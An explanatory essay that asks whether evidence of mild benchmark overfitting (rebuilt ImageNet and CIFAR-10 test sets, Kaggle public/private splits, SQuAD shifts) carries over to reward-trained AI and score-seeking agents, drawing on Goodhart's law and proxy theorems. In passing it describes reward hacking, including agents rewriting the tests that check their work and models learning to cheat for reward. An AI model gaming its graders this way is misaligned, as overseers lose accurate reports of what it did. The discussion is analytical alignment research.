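# Whether benign benchmark-overfitting results transfer to strongly optimized AI systems

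## What it means to overfit a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing machine learning models. Researchers use them to decide which methods work, and companies quote the results when they release a new system. In the usual sense, a model overfits a benchmark when its score is partly due to the particular test questions and would fall on new ones. A score can also mislead because the grading rewards the wrong thing, which is a separate problem with different remedies. Much of the dispute over whether the history of benchmarks is a good guide to more strongly optimized AI systems depends on the difference between these two problems.

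### Training sets, test sets and leaderboards

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to fit examples. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the examples are thousands of small pictures, each labeled with the correct digit. These pictures are the training set. A model can do well on them by memorizing them, so developers score it on a test set of pictures kept out of training.

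*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem, such as identifying the digit in an image; a dataset split into a training set and a test set; a metric, such as the percentage of right answers; and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. The format spread in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to know whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. The best-known digit benchmark, MNIST, no longer separates good methods from bad ones, because the best models get about 99.87% right. The leading benchmark of the 2010s was ImageNet, in which models assign photographs to a thousand classes.

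A test score is an estimate of how well a model will perform on future examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for trusting it: the test examples must be independent of the model, they must be drawn at random from the same source as the future examples, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is easy to meet. With 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point either way, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019).

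### How a test set loses its independence

It is harder to keep a model independent of the test set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes competitions in which teams repeatedly submit models and see how each one scores on the same hidden examples. Teams continue with changes that improve the score and try something else when it drops. Once a team has changed its model because of a score, the model depends on the test set, including its quirks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that feedback alone is enough to cause this, even if nobody sees a test example. Adaptive overfitting is the resulting inflation in a score, which arises because people chose or designed later models in light of earlier scores on the same test set.

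Suppose that 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on the same 10,000 examples. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the top score on the leaderboard will be about 81%, one point above that model's true accuracy.

Picking a winner from a finished list is the mild case. Overfitting can get much worse when each new model builds on the scores of earlier ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, 2021) gives worst-case bounds for both cases. For *k* models fixed in advance and *n* test examples, the possible error grows only with √(log *k* / *n*), so even a million models do little harm to a large test set. For models chosen adaptively, the bound is useless by the time *k* reaches *n*. Neither bound predicts how much overfitting will occur in practice.

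The textbook remedy is to choose among versions of a model using a separate set of examples, the validation set, so that developers use the test set only once. Developers do not always follow this advice. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known image and language models whose developers picked their settings on the same data that they reported results on.

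### The sampling gap and the proxy gap

A proxy is the measure that somebody optimizes in place of the goal that people care about. A test score is a proxy twice over. It stands in for the score that the model would get on unlimited examples, and that score stands in for whatever people want the model to do. Take three quantities for one model:

- *A*, its score on a particular test set;
- *B*, its expected score on fresh examples of the same kind, marked in the same way;
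- *C*, how well it does what people want, on the same scale.

The total overstatement is *A* − *C*, and it splits exactly into two parts:

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

The sampling gap is *A* − *B*. The proxy gap is *B* − *C*.

A spelling test can have a sampling gap without a proxy gap. A teacher wants pupils to learn a list of 500 words and tests them on the same 20 every week. After a month the pupils score full marks but still misspell much of the list. The test has no proxy gap because the teacher wants to know what share of the 500 words each pupil can spell, and the test is marked on correct spelling. Testing pupils on a new random sample of 20 words would reveal the problem, and drawing a new sample regularly would fix it.

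A call center that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour can have a proxy gap without a sampling gap. The firm counts every call, thousands a month, and next month's calls would give the same figure. But the staff have learned to get callers off the line quickly, whether or not they have solved the caller's problem. More data does not help, because the firm measures every new call the same way.

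Freiesleben and Zezulka make nearly the same distinction in terms from psychological testing. Internal validity allows an inference from *A* to *B*. Construct validity covers the further assumptions needed for an inference to anything like *C*, which statistics alone cannot supply.

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, they found that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones, despite great care to match them. A drop in accuracy caused by this extra difficulty belongs to the proxy gap, to the extent that people wanted models to handle such images too. It is not a sampling gap, because the new images come from a slightly different distribution.

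A proxy gap also does not always do damage. If a grader (whatever assigns the score) gives every answer five points too many, the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. The gap does damage when the grader ranks answers in the wrong order. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls a reward misspecified whenever the proxy fails to preserve the order of the true objective. It also defines the proxy gap separately for each output and with the opposite sign, as true value minus proxy.

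### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes for the measure. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law.

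In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest proxy values also selects for noise that raises the score. The hundred equally good models above are an example. Noise from the draw of test examples produces a sampling gap, while noise in the grader that recurs on fresh examples produces a proxy gap.

The extremal kind, which concerns the proxy gap, occurs when optimization pushes the proxy to unusual values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit.

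In the causal kind, someone breaks the connection between the measure and the goal by acting on the measure itself or on a link between the two. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without teaching students anything, which again creates a proxy gap.

The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Adversarial cases also mainly involve the proxy gap, with some exceptions. For example, a company that trains its model on leaked test answers is gaming the leaderboard, but this creates a sampling gap, because the model would score lower on fresh questions.

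Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. This is usually called optimization pressure, meaning how far a process pushes the proxy above its starting level. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives a similar summary of the later literature, in which the gap widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

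Optimizing an imperfect proxy can still serve the goal. In the regressional case with normally distributed noise, selecting harder still yields more of the goal, though less than the proxy score would suggest. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that tries to distinguish cases where optimizing a proxy serves the goal from cases where it does harm. Saying that Goodhart's law applies is therefore not very informative without knowing which mechanism is at work and how strongly the proxy is being optimized.

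### Who or what does the optimizing

The reassuring evidence about benchmarks comes from a research community in which thousands of people train models on the training set, publish the ones that score well on the test set, and build on one another's successes. The test set influences the models only through these researchers' choices, such as which designs to keep and whether to lower the learning rate. Each trained model gives them only one or a few scores, but the total number of scores is large. Hardt's later essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes.

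Gradient training against a reward adjusts the parameters of a single model. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm nudges each parameter in the direction that makes high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Wang and colleagues describe three sorts of grader for language models: a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), another AI model acting as judge, and an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests. The score in this kind of training shapes the parameters directly, whereas a test score in the research community only helps people decide which finished model to keep.

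An agent searching for a high score is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. In the experiments in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), an agent repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model with it and requests the model's score on a validation set. This is the researchers' routine, done faster. Bertran and colleagues are concerned with the difference between the validation score and the true expected score, which is a sampling gap. An agent with wider access can also do things that are not part of that routine, such as rewriting the tests that are supposed to check its work. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score through a flaw in the grader or the task setup instead of doing the task as intended.

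### What "benign" can mean

"Benign overfitting" is an established technical term for when models fit even the noise in their training set and still predict well on new examples. The abstract *What is overfitting?* (2021) lists it separately from adaptive overfitting. In arguments about test-set reuse, "benign" has at least three other meanings, and people shift between them.

Overfitting a benchmark can inflate scores only slightly. Fregonara and colleagues measured this inflation by training 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, then compared the test scores of the version that did best on the test set and the version that did best on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, the two scores were the same in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same version. In 20 of the 24 combinations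 of model type and benchmark that they report in detail, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeat runs.

To check that overfitting was possible, the researchers also trained models directly on the test examples, and accuracy on both image benchmarks rose to 100%. So the inflation was small because choosing among 30 versions exploits a test set only weakly, not because these test sets are hard to exploit. The experiment measures only the sampling gap, so a score with no inflation of this kind can still come from a grader that rewards the wrong thing.

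"Benign" can also mean that models keep their ranking even when their scores change. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Hardt regards rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Fregonara and colleagues call tuning on the test set "relatively benign" on the same grounds, provided everybody does it, because a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one that was not. A ranking is enough for somebody choosing between two models, but not for somebody who needs to know whether the better one is safe to rely on.

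"Benign" can also mean that people notice errors and correct them, however large the errors were in the meantime. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) presents a system for maintaining benchmarks in which AI models write code for digital circuits. Its agents look for flawed test items to revise, and reword task descriptions to find out which items the models have overfitted. On Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, organizers base the final ranking on a separate test set that they use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* uses these final results to check the public leaderboards. Overfitting being benign in this sense depends on someone having a second measure that the optimization has not affected, and checking it in time.

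Years of test-set reuse did little damage to rankings on ImageNet and in Kaggle competitions. This is evidence about people choosing among finished models, and mostly about the sampling gap. The question is whether it also gives good reason to expect mild, correctable failures when gradient training or a searching agent drives up a score, often from a grader that has a proxy gap from the start. The answer depends on why reuse did so little harm, and on whether those reasons still hold under stronger optimization with fewer independent checks.

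## The case for transfer: years of benchmark reuse did little harm

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test sets for about a decade. Most researchers assumed this had inflated the scores, and worst-case theory did not rule it out. Several groups checked and found much less inflation than expected. People who think imperfect measures are a manageable problem in AI can cite this as a case where serious harm was theoretically possible but did not occur.

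### Rebuilding the test sets

The direct way to look for a sampling gap is to score old models on fresh examples from the same source. Nobody had kept part of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet in reserve, so Recht and colleagues repeated the process that had produced the original test sets. For CIFAR-10, they drew new pictures from the same larger collection, and two of the researchers did the labeling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs from around the same years as the originals and paid crowdworkers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. They mixed in some original ImageNet photographs to compare how often the workers accepted old and new images. The new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test set has 10,000.

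All the published models tested did worse on the new images. The losses ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For the best ImageNet model, the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

Such a loss may occur because the models adapted to the old test images or because the new images are harder. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing a long series of models, since later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If adaptation caused the losses, the later, higher-scoring models should lose the most, and part of each gain on the old images should disappear on the new ones. On a graph of new scores against old scores, the line through the models would have a slope below 1 and would flatten toward the top.

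Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. On ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method called random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Few models moved far in the ranking. The ImageNet leader dropped to third place, and AlexNet stayed in 64th.

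In a further experiment, the researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labeled photographs. In the main version, they matched the old test set on how often crowdworkers accepted an image, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. When they used only images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. With the images that workers accepted most often, it was 2.1 points higher. The models' tuning history was the same in all three cases, so the selection of images alone can move accuracy by 14 points. Harder images are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the losses. The main version was no harder than the original by the crowdworkers' acceptance rate, and the researchers could not say what made its images more difficult for the models.

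The slopes are also weaker evidence than they look. When a test set becomes harder for every model, models near 100% accuracy tend to lose fewer points than those in the middle of the range, because they have fewer borderline images left to get wrong. This alone can push the slope above 1. Recht and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. They also convert accuracies to a probit scale, which expresses a percentage in standard deviations of a bell curve and so stretches out both ends of the accuracy range.

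On that scale, the classifiers in the paper's main table all lost similar amounts, from 0.42 to 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.31 to 0.36 on ImageNet. A uniform increase in difficulty would therefore explain the results fairly well without any overfitting, though the best models could still have overfit by a small amount. The results do rule out the feared scenario in which test scores kept rising while real accuracy did not improve.

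*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) did the same for a language benchmark. In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a model reads a passage from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer a question. Its F1 score, out of 100, measures how much those words overlap with people's answers. The researchers took 48 new articles from the list used to build SQuAD, in versions from around the same date, and had crowdworkers write questions under nearly identical instructions. On these questions, more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard scored an average of only 1.5 F1 points lower than on the original test.

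This time the slope was 0.92, so better models lost slightly more, as expected from overfitting. The top model, XLNet, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a much weaker one fell from 77.2 to 76.5. But human scores fell by about as much as XLNet's. Members of the research team, who had not been selected for their scores on the old questions, answered about a thousand questions from each set and scored 95.1 on the old ones and 92.4 on the new ones. The line through the models also showed no sign of flattening at the top. Even if overfitting caused the whole departure from a slope of 1, a ten-point gain on the leaderboard would still have meant a gain of about nine points on new questions.

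SQuAD also has a development set, which researchers use heavily to choose between models and which anyone can download with its answers. Scores on it closely match scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, which their developers had trained directly on the development set. The comparison can evidently detect overfitting of that kind, which makes the close match for the other models more convincing.

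### Competitions with a hidden second test set

If any tuning on a test set inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, the slope test would not detect it, because the slope and the ranking would look the same as they do without overfitting. Recht and colleagues say that they cannot rule this out, and that testing for it would probably require a second test set from exactly the same distribution as the first, not one collected years later.

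Kaggle organizers shuffle a competition's test examples and split them into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for every example without knowing which part it belongs to, and they see only their public score until the competition ends. If the split is random, neither part is systematically harder, so public scores that are consistently higher than private ones indicate a sampling gap.

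*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and examines in most detail the 34 that used accuracy as the metric. In 29 of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two percentage points, and the differences were spread evenly above and below zero. If tuning routinely inflated scores by several points, nearly all the differences would have been positive.

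Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the researchers looked separately at the top tenth. Of the four competitions with the most submissions (up to 35,000), two showed almost no gap. Public scores were about one point too high in the third and about one point too low in the fourth.

Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organizers had not properly randomized the data split. Another used brain recordings from only seven people, so its 4,000 test examples were far from independent. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. The researchers do not count any of the five as a case of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Setting these cases aside is fair when judging large benchmarks, but theory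 predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, so the reassuring result does not extend to them.

A stricter analysis did find signs of overfitting. The researchers calculated how large a gap between public and private scores would arise by chance if each submission had its own random split. Larger gaps were common, and they were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as expected if contestants were adapting to the public test set. This evidence is not conclusive, because the calculation wrongly treats submissions as independent. Also, in a test set with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap will stand out from chance. Some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to mislead anybody about which methods worked.

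Kaggle competitions are limited as evidence because, as Miller and colleagues point out, they are smaller than the famous benchmarks and have not been through years of intense work by a whole research community. The rebuilt test sets cover long-term reuse but cannot rule out a constant inflation of scores. The Kaggle data make a large constant inflation unlikely, but only for shorter contests. Substantial overfitting is unlikely to have escaped both.

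### Tuning on the test set on purpose

These studies all look back at what researchers and contestants had already done. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues instead produced the overfitting themselves, in the experiment described earlier. They compared picking the best of 30 versions of a model by test score with picking it by validation score.

Picking by test score gave a small but statistically significant advantage for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark. The advantage was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller benchmark in which models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The same model type came first under both selection methods on every benchmark, and the full ranking of the eight types was identical on three of the five. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbors swapped places. The pair that swapped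 on MRPC was only 0.3 points apart, while repeat runs of the same model typically differed by more than a point.

The researchers then tried the selected CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models picked by test score and those picked by validation score did equally well, within the usual variation between runs. The first group had lost its advantage, as one would expect if it came only from the original test examples. Picking models by test score had inflated the reported score but had not led to a worse choice.

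Increasing the number of versions made little difference in the one case where the researchers tried it. With 100 versions instead of 30, and larger test and validation sets, the two methods still picked the same version in 16 of 30 runs.

### Hardt on why benchmarks worked

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle analysis, writes of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Researchers put test sets on the internet and competed on them for years, although statisticians would have kept them locked away. Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including the one from Goodhart's law, but thinks they drove real progress.

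His account depends on the difference between scores and rankings. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models carries over much better. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking holds on many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

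The constant inflation that Recht and colleagues could not exclude matters much less when the goal is to rank models, because it would leave their order intact. The focus on rankings may also explain why a field could make progress with test sets that nobody had protected, since researchers mainly needed to know which ideas to keep. It does not explain why the errors were so small or so evenly spread, for which theorists have proposed several reasons, such as the similarity of the models' mistakes.

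Most of the evidence about test-set reuse concerns the sampling gap, but the ImageNot result also provides some evidence about the proxy gap, because the ranking of models held up on a different dataset. People used ImageNet to look for better methods of recognizing images in general, and competing on it helped them find such methods.

The SQuAD results were more mixed. Besides the new Wikipedia questions, Miller and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Models with higher SQuAD scores generally did better on these too, so the progress was real. But model scores fell on average by 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on the Reddit posts and 17.4 on the reviews, while human scores fell by 3 points at most. The leaderboard was therefore a poor guide to performance on the reviews, where XLNet, the leader on SQuAD,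 came fifth. XLNet also lost nearly 10 points on the newspaper articles.

### From benchmarks to AI training

Nobody seems to have published the full argument from this record to more strongly optimized AI systems. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. For years, researchers optimized benchmark scores as hard as they could.
2. Little harm followed. Some scores were too high, but models with better scores were nearly always better models.
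3. Training an AI system against a reward, or letting an agent search for a high score, is the same kind of process.
4. So when the measures used in such training are imperfect, the failures should be mild, visible and fixable.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least as a description of how hard people tried. Freiesleben and Zezulka call benchmarking the "iron rule" of machine learning, because the case for a new algorithm largely depends on beating the best previous score. Companies competed over ImageNet results, and many Kaggle competitions offer prize money. People therefore had strong reason to look for any easy way to raise their scores without improving their models.

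The evidence above supports the second premise for rankings on large test sets, and somewhat less firmly for the scores themselves.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Its defenders can point out that benchmark reuse and gradient training follow the same basic loop, in which something produces a candidate, a measure scores it, and changes that raise the score are kept. Gradient training repeats the loop faster and makes finer adjustments, but on this view that is a difference of degree. Since a decade of reuse produced a gap of a point or so, a stronger process might produce a gap of several points, which developers could still notice and correct.

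A more modest version of the argument does not need the two processes to be so alike, so it is harder to refute by listing their differences. Warnings about test-set reuse and about training on imperfect rewards both rest on the idea that an optimizer will eventually exploit the errors in its measure. For benchmarks, the worst-case theory was mathematically correct but a poor guide to what happened. Miller and colleagues conclude that benchmarks supported progress for much longer "than reasoning from first principles might have suggested". A similar argument about AI training should then count for less until someone demonstrates the failure in practice. But this is only a reason to distrust predictions, so it does not apply where researchers have measured what training against an imperfect reward does.

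The three parts of the conclusion do not have equal support. The small gaps support "mild". A few researchers with a modest budget could rebuild a famous test set and measure the damage, which supports "visible". The benchmark record contains much less evidence for "fixable", because there was hardly anything to fix.

### Who holds a similar view

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, holds the closest well-known position. In an early issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, he wrote that his main reason for optimism was that "we will see problems in advance, and we will solve them". He put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future, at around 90%. He thought he and pessimists probably disagreed about whether researchers will solve the problems or only apply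 patches that stop working as systems become more capable. His estimate relied heavily on progress being gradual. If capabilities jumped suddenly, he thought disaster was more likely than not, though he was much less confident in that figure.

The same issue summarizes an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that is closer in form to the benchmark argument. Economists have long studied what happens when one person works for another under imperfect incentives. According to Hanson, the losses they find tend to be limited, even when the worker is smarter than the employer. Shah disagreed, at least for perfectly rational agents, and asked for specific papers.

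In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah also gives fairness problems as an example of an ordinary, tolerable failure. Companies kept deploying AI systems despite concerns about fairness, and he thinks this was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the harm while people worked on the problem. His interviewer replied that a future system might fail in ways that nobody recognizes. That objection challenges the claim that failures will be visible, and the benchmark record does little to answer it, because a test set's flaws aren't deliberately hidden.

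Shah still held much the same view when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. He expects people to see many of the problems early and make progress on them by trial and error. He accepts that training can teach models to cheat for reward, but expects the effect to be limited. Developers will train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so the natural prediction is that a model will seek whatever reward it can get within that time. A plan to take over the world would require much longer-term goals.

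But Shah rejects an inference similar to the one from benchmarks. When Wiblin asked whether the good behavior of current models made him optimistic, Shah said it was not much evidence about future ones. His original worries are about systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, and current systems do not yet raise that problem. He still accepts something close to the conclusion, because he finds the arguments for catastrophe unconvincing and expects there to be time to iterate.

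### What the benchmark researchers do not claim

Recht and colleagues interpret their reassuring results more cautiously than people who use them to argue for transfer. They write that their experiments "rule out the most dangerous form" of adaptive overfitting, but not every form. They ask for more data, especially from settings where adaptive overfitting does occur. They also regard the drop in accuracy as a warning. The new test sets were unusually mild, with images from the same source and no adversary, yet the models' accuracy still fell by up to 15 points.

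The Kaggle analysis covers only classification, in which a model chooses among fixed categories, and leaves open whether overfitting is worse in regression, where a model predicts a number. It compares scores and deliberately leaves out changes in rank, because near-tied submissions can swap places by luck. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, recall being "deeply surprised" by the lack of overfitting and describe the analysis as showing that public scores predict the final rank order. But the analysis supports a looser claim, that overfitting did not much change which submissions were among the best.

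Sculley and colleagues argue that the traditional way of evaluating models fails for generative AI, mainly because test material leaks into the data the models have already seen. Hardt also thinks that benchmark reuse did little harm mostly because the field was lucky, and that it may be less lucky with language models.

Fregonara and colleagues come closest to discussing stronger optimization. They describe random search, which they used in their experiment, as a weak way to exploit a test set because it doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Methods that do could produce larger gaps, and so could many research groups working on the same test set for years. They limit their conclusion to "honest" random search with budgets like theirs.

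## The case against transfer: choosing among research models is weak optimization

Critics of the transfer argument can accept all the benchmark results. They reject the premise that training a system against a reward is the same kind of process as competing on a test set. In their view, a research community that chooses among finished models optimizes only weakly for the test score, however hard its members work.

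### The objection in premises

Different writers have defended different parts of the objection. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. On benchmarks, researchers only chose among a limited number of models, which people had built to do the task.
2. Training against a reward changes the system itself, in whatever direction raises the proxy.
3. The harm from an imperfect proxy depends on how hard the process pushes on it.
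4. Reward training has fewer independent checks than the benchmarks had.
5. So mild results under weak pressure say little about what happens under strong pressure.

Choosing among models is weak optimization because the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of models. In the earlier example of equally good models tested on 10,000 examples, luck added about one percentage point to the score of the best of 100. It would add about 1.6 points to the best of 15,000, roughly the number of papers with CIFAR-10 results. Adaptive choices can inflate scores more than this calculation allows for. But nearly all the candidates were genuinely designed to recognize images, so a search among them was unlikely to find a program that only exploited quirks of the test set.

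However, the number of candidates can grow. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models competitive research as making *K* attempts and reporting the best one. Competition increases *K*, and so does AI, by making each attempt easier.

The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues supports the distinction between choosing a model and training one. Picking the best of 30 models barely inflated CIFAR-10 scores, while training on the test examples produced perfect scores.

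Similar signs appear in language models. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites the benchmark IFBench, whose developers trained models to follow a small set of automatically checkable instructions. The models overfit to those instructions and did poorly on new ones. OpenAI tested a model at successive stages of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward) and found that the model mainly became more sensitive to the grader's preferences.

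The premise about checks rests on the openness of benchmark research, where anyone could download CIFAR-10, retest the published models and publish the results. A reward model, by contrast, usually belongs to one developer, and a training run can make thousands of updates before a person looks at what has changed. This premise is also the easiest for developers to make false, because they can add checks.

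### Why more pressure could change the result

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal and so accepts any option whose proxy score is above some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure. Suppose the decision-maker learned how the proxy relates to the goal from ordinary cases, where the relationship looks linear. Observations made under low pressure come from this range, so they may miss terms that are too small to notice there but become large outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant think Goodhart effects are especially important for AI because it adds so much optimization power.

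They also distinguish selecting from intervening. Selecting among existing options can cause the regressional and extremal effects, but the causal effect requires someone to act on the system. Researchers who pick a model from a leaderboard are selecting, whereas an agent that edits its own tests is intervening, which makes causal failures possible.

Garrabrant's 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies* gives a simple example of why the strength of optimization matters. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499, it is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, and changing the target to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a million draws, the number you keep will almost certainly be near 1 if the target is 0.499 and near 0 if it is 0.501. A small error in the target that has no visible effect under weak optimization can determine the outcome under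 strong optimization. By analogy, two graders could produce the same leaderboard for years and still lead to very different systems if developers trained hard against them.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that, in practice, developers often need a proxy because checking whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human work, but they must avoid optimizing the proxy too much.

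According to the strong version of Goodhart's law, if people optimize a proxy effectively enough, results on the actual goal end up worse than if they had done nothing. This claim generalizes from ordinary overfitting, in which error on the training examples keeps falling as training continues, while error on new examples may fall for a while and then rise.

Selecting for luck does not explain a decline in true value. The luckiest of 100 equally good models has an inflated score, but it is no worse than the others. A decline requires something that links higher proxy scores to lower true value, such as a trade-off between them.

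Machine learning also provides an exception to the strong version of the claim, that harm always increases with optimization power. A curve with four adjustable parameters is usually too stiff to pass through ten scattered points. A curve with ten can hit them all, but often only by swinging wildly in between. With 10,000 parameters, training can find a curve that hits every point and stays smooth, so a more powerful model can overfit less harmfully. But this exception concerns learning from too few examples, and a larger model does not correct a grader that gives wrong answers higher scores.

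### When an incomplete goal does unlimited harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a trade-off through which optimizing a proxy can make the true goal worse. In its model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a proxy that counts only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. Resources are limited, so past some point, more of one feature requires less of another. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is none.

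The proxy gives no credit for the omitted features, so the robot will give up any amount of them for the smallest gain in a counted feature. If the process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. The main theorem gives conditions under which true utility falls below any level one cares to name:

- moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable;
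- at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the result holds for every incomplete proxy that rises with the features it counts, and for every optimization method that gets close enough to the maximum.

In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system wants ad revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can total at most 100. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises true utility at first, but later drops it below where it started.

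In this example, the loss is limited. The best balance is 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Unlimited loss requires a feature that can keep falling and frees up resources as it falls. The theorem does not show whether real goals have such features.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) wrote that the assumption that more of every feature is better was "doing a lot of work", and thought the paper's model was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. Another reviewer objected that engineers design AI systems for limited tasks and test each objective. That objection is weaker now that developers train general-purpose agents.

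Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss. If the proxy counts the features that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use, and the robot does not waste resources, then small gains in the proxy are also gains in true utility. The person has to update the proxy as the world changes, and the robot must not change things faster than the person can react. In the Imbue interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell describes such proxies as giving "local directions of improvement" instead of defining what people want in the long run. A third reviewer noted that choosing the right features seems to require already knowing the true preferences.

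Researchers have applied something like this remedy to benchmarks. They moved from MNIST to harder datasets when MNIST scores stopped being informative, and they had years to do so. The model is therefore consistent with the benign benchmark results, but it still predicts trouble for a fixed proxy that a system optimizes faster than people can revise it.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

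If moderate optimization helps and too much does harm, developers could try to stop in between. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can work out in advance where to stop. They first argue that a trained system will not do quite what its developers want, for two reasons. Training has limited data, model size and computing power, so it does not find the system that best satisfies the objective, and the objective is only a proxy for what the developers want.

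Maier and colleagues then draw on theorems about how often extreme errors in a proxy occur compared with extreme values of the goal. Depending on how the two compare, further optimization can stay useful, become useless or do harm. To find out which case applies, developers would need a mathematical description of the true goal, and if they had one, they would not need a proxy. Human preferences are complex, so a proxy can go wrong in many ways. Maier and colleagues therefore consider the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They call for limiting optimization by stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent.

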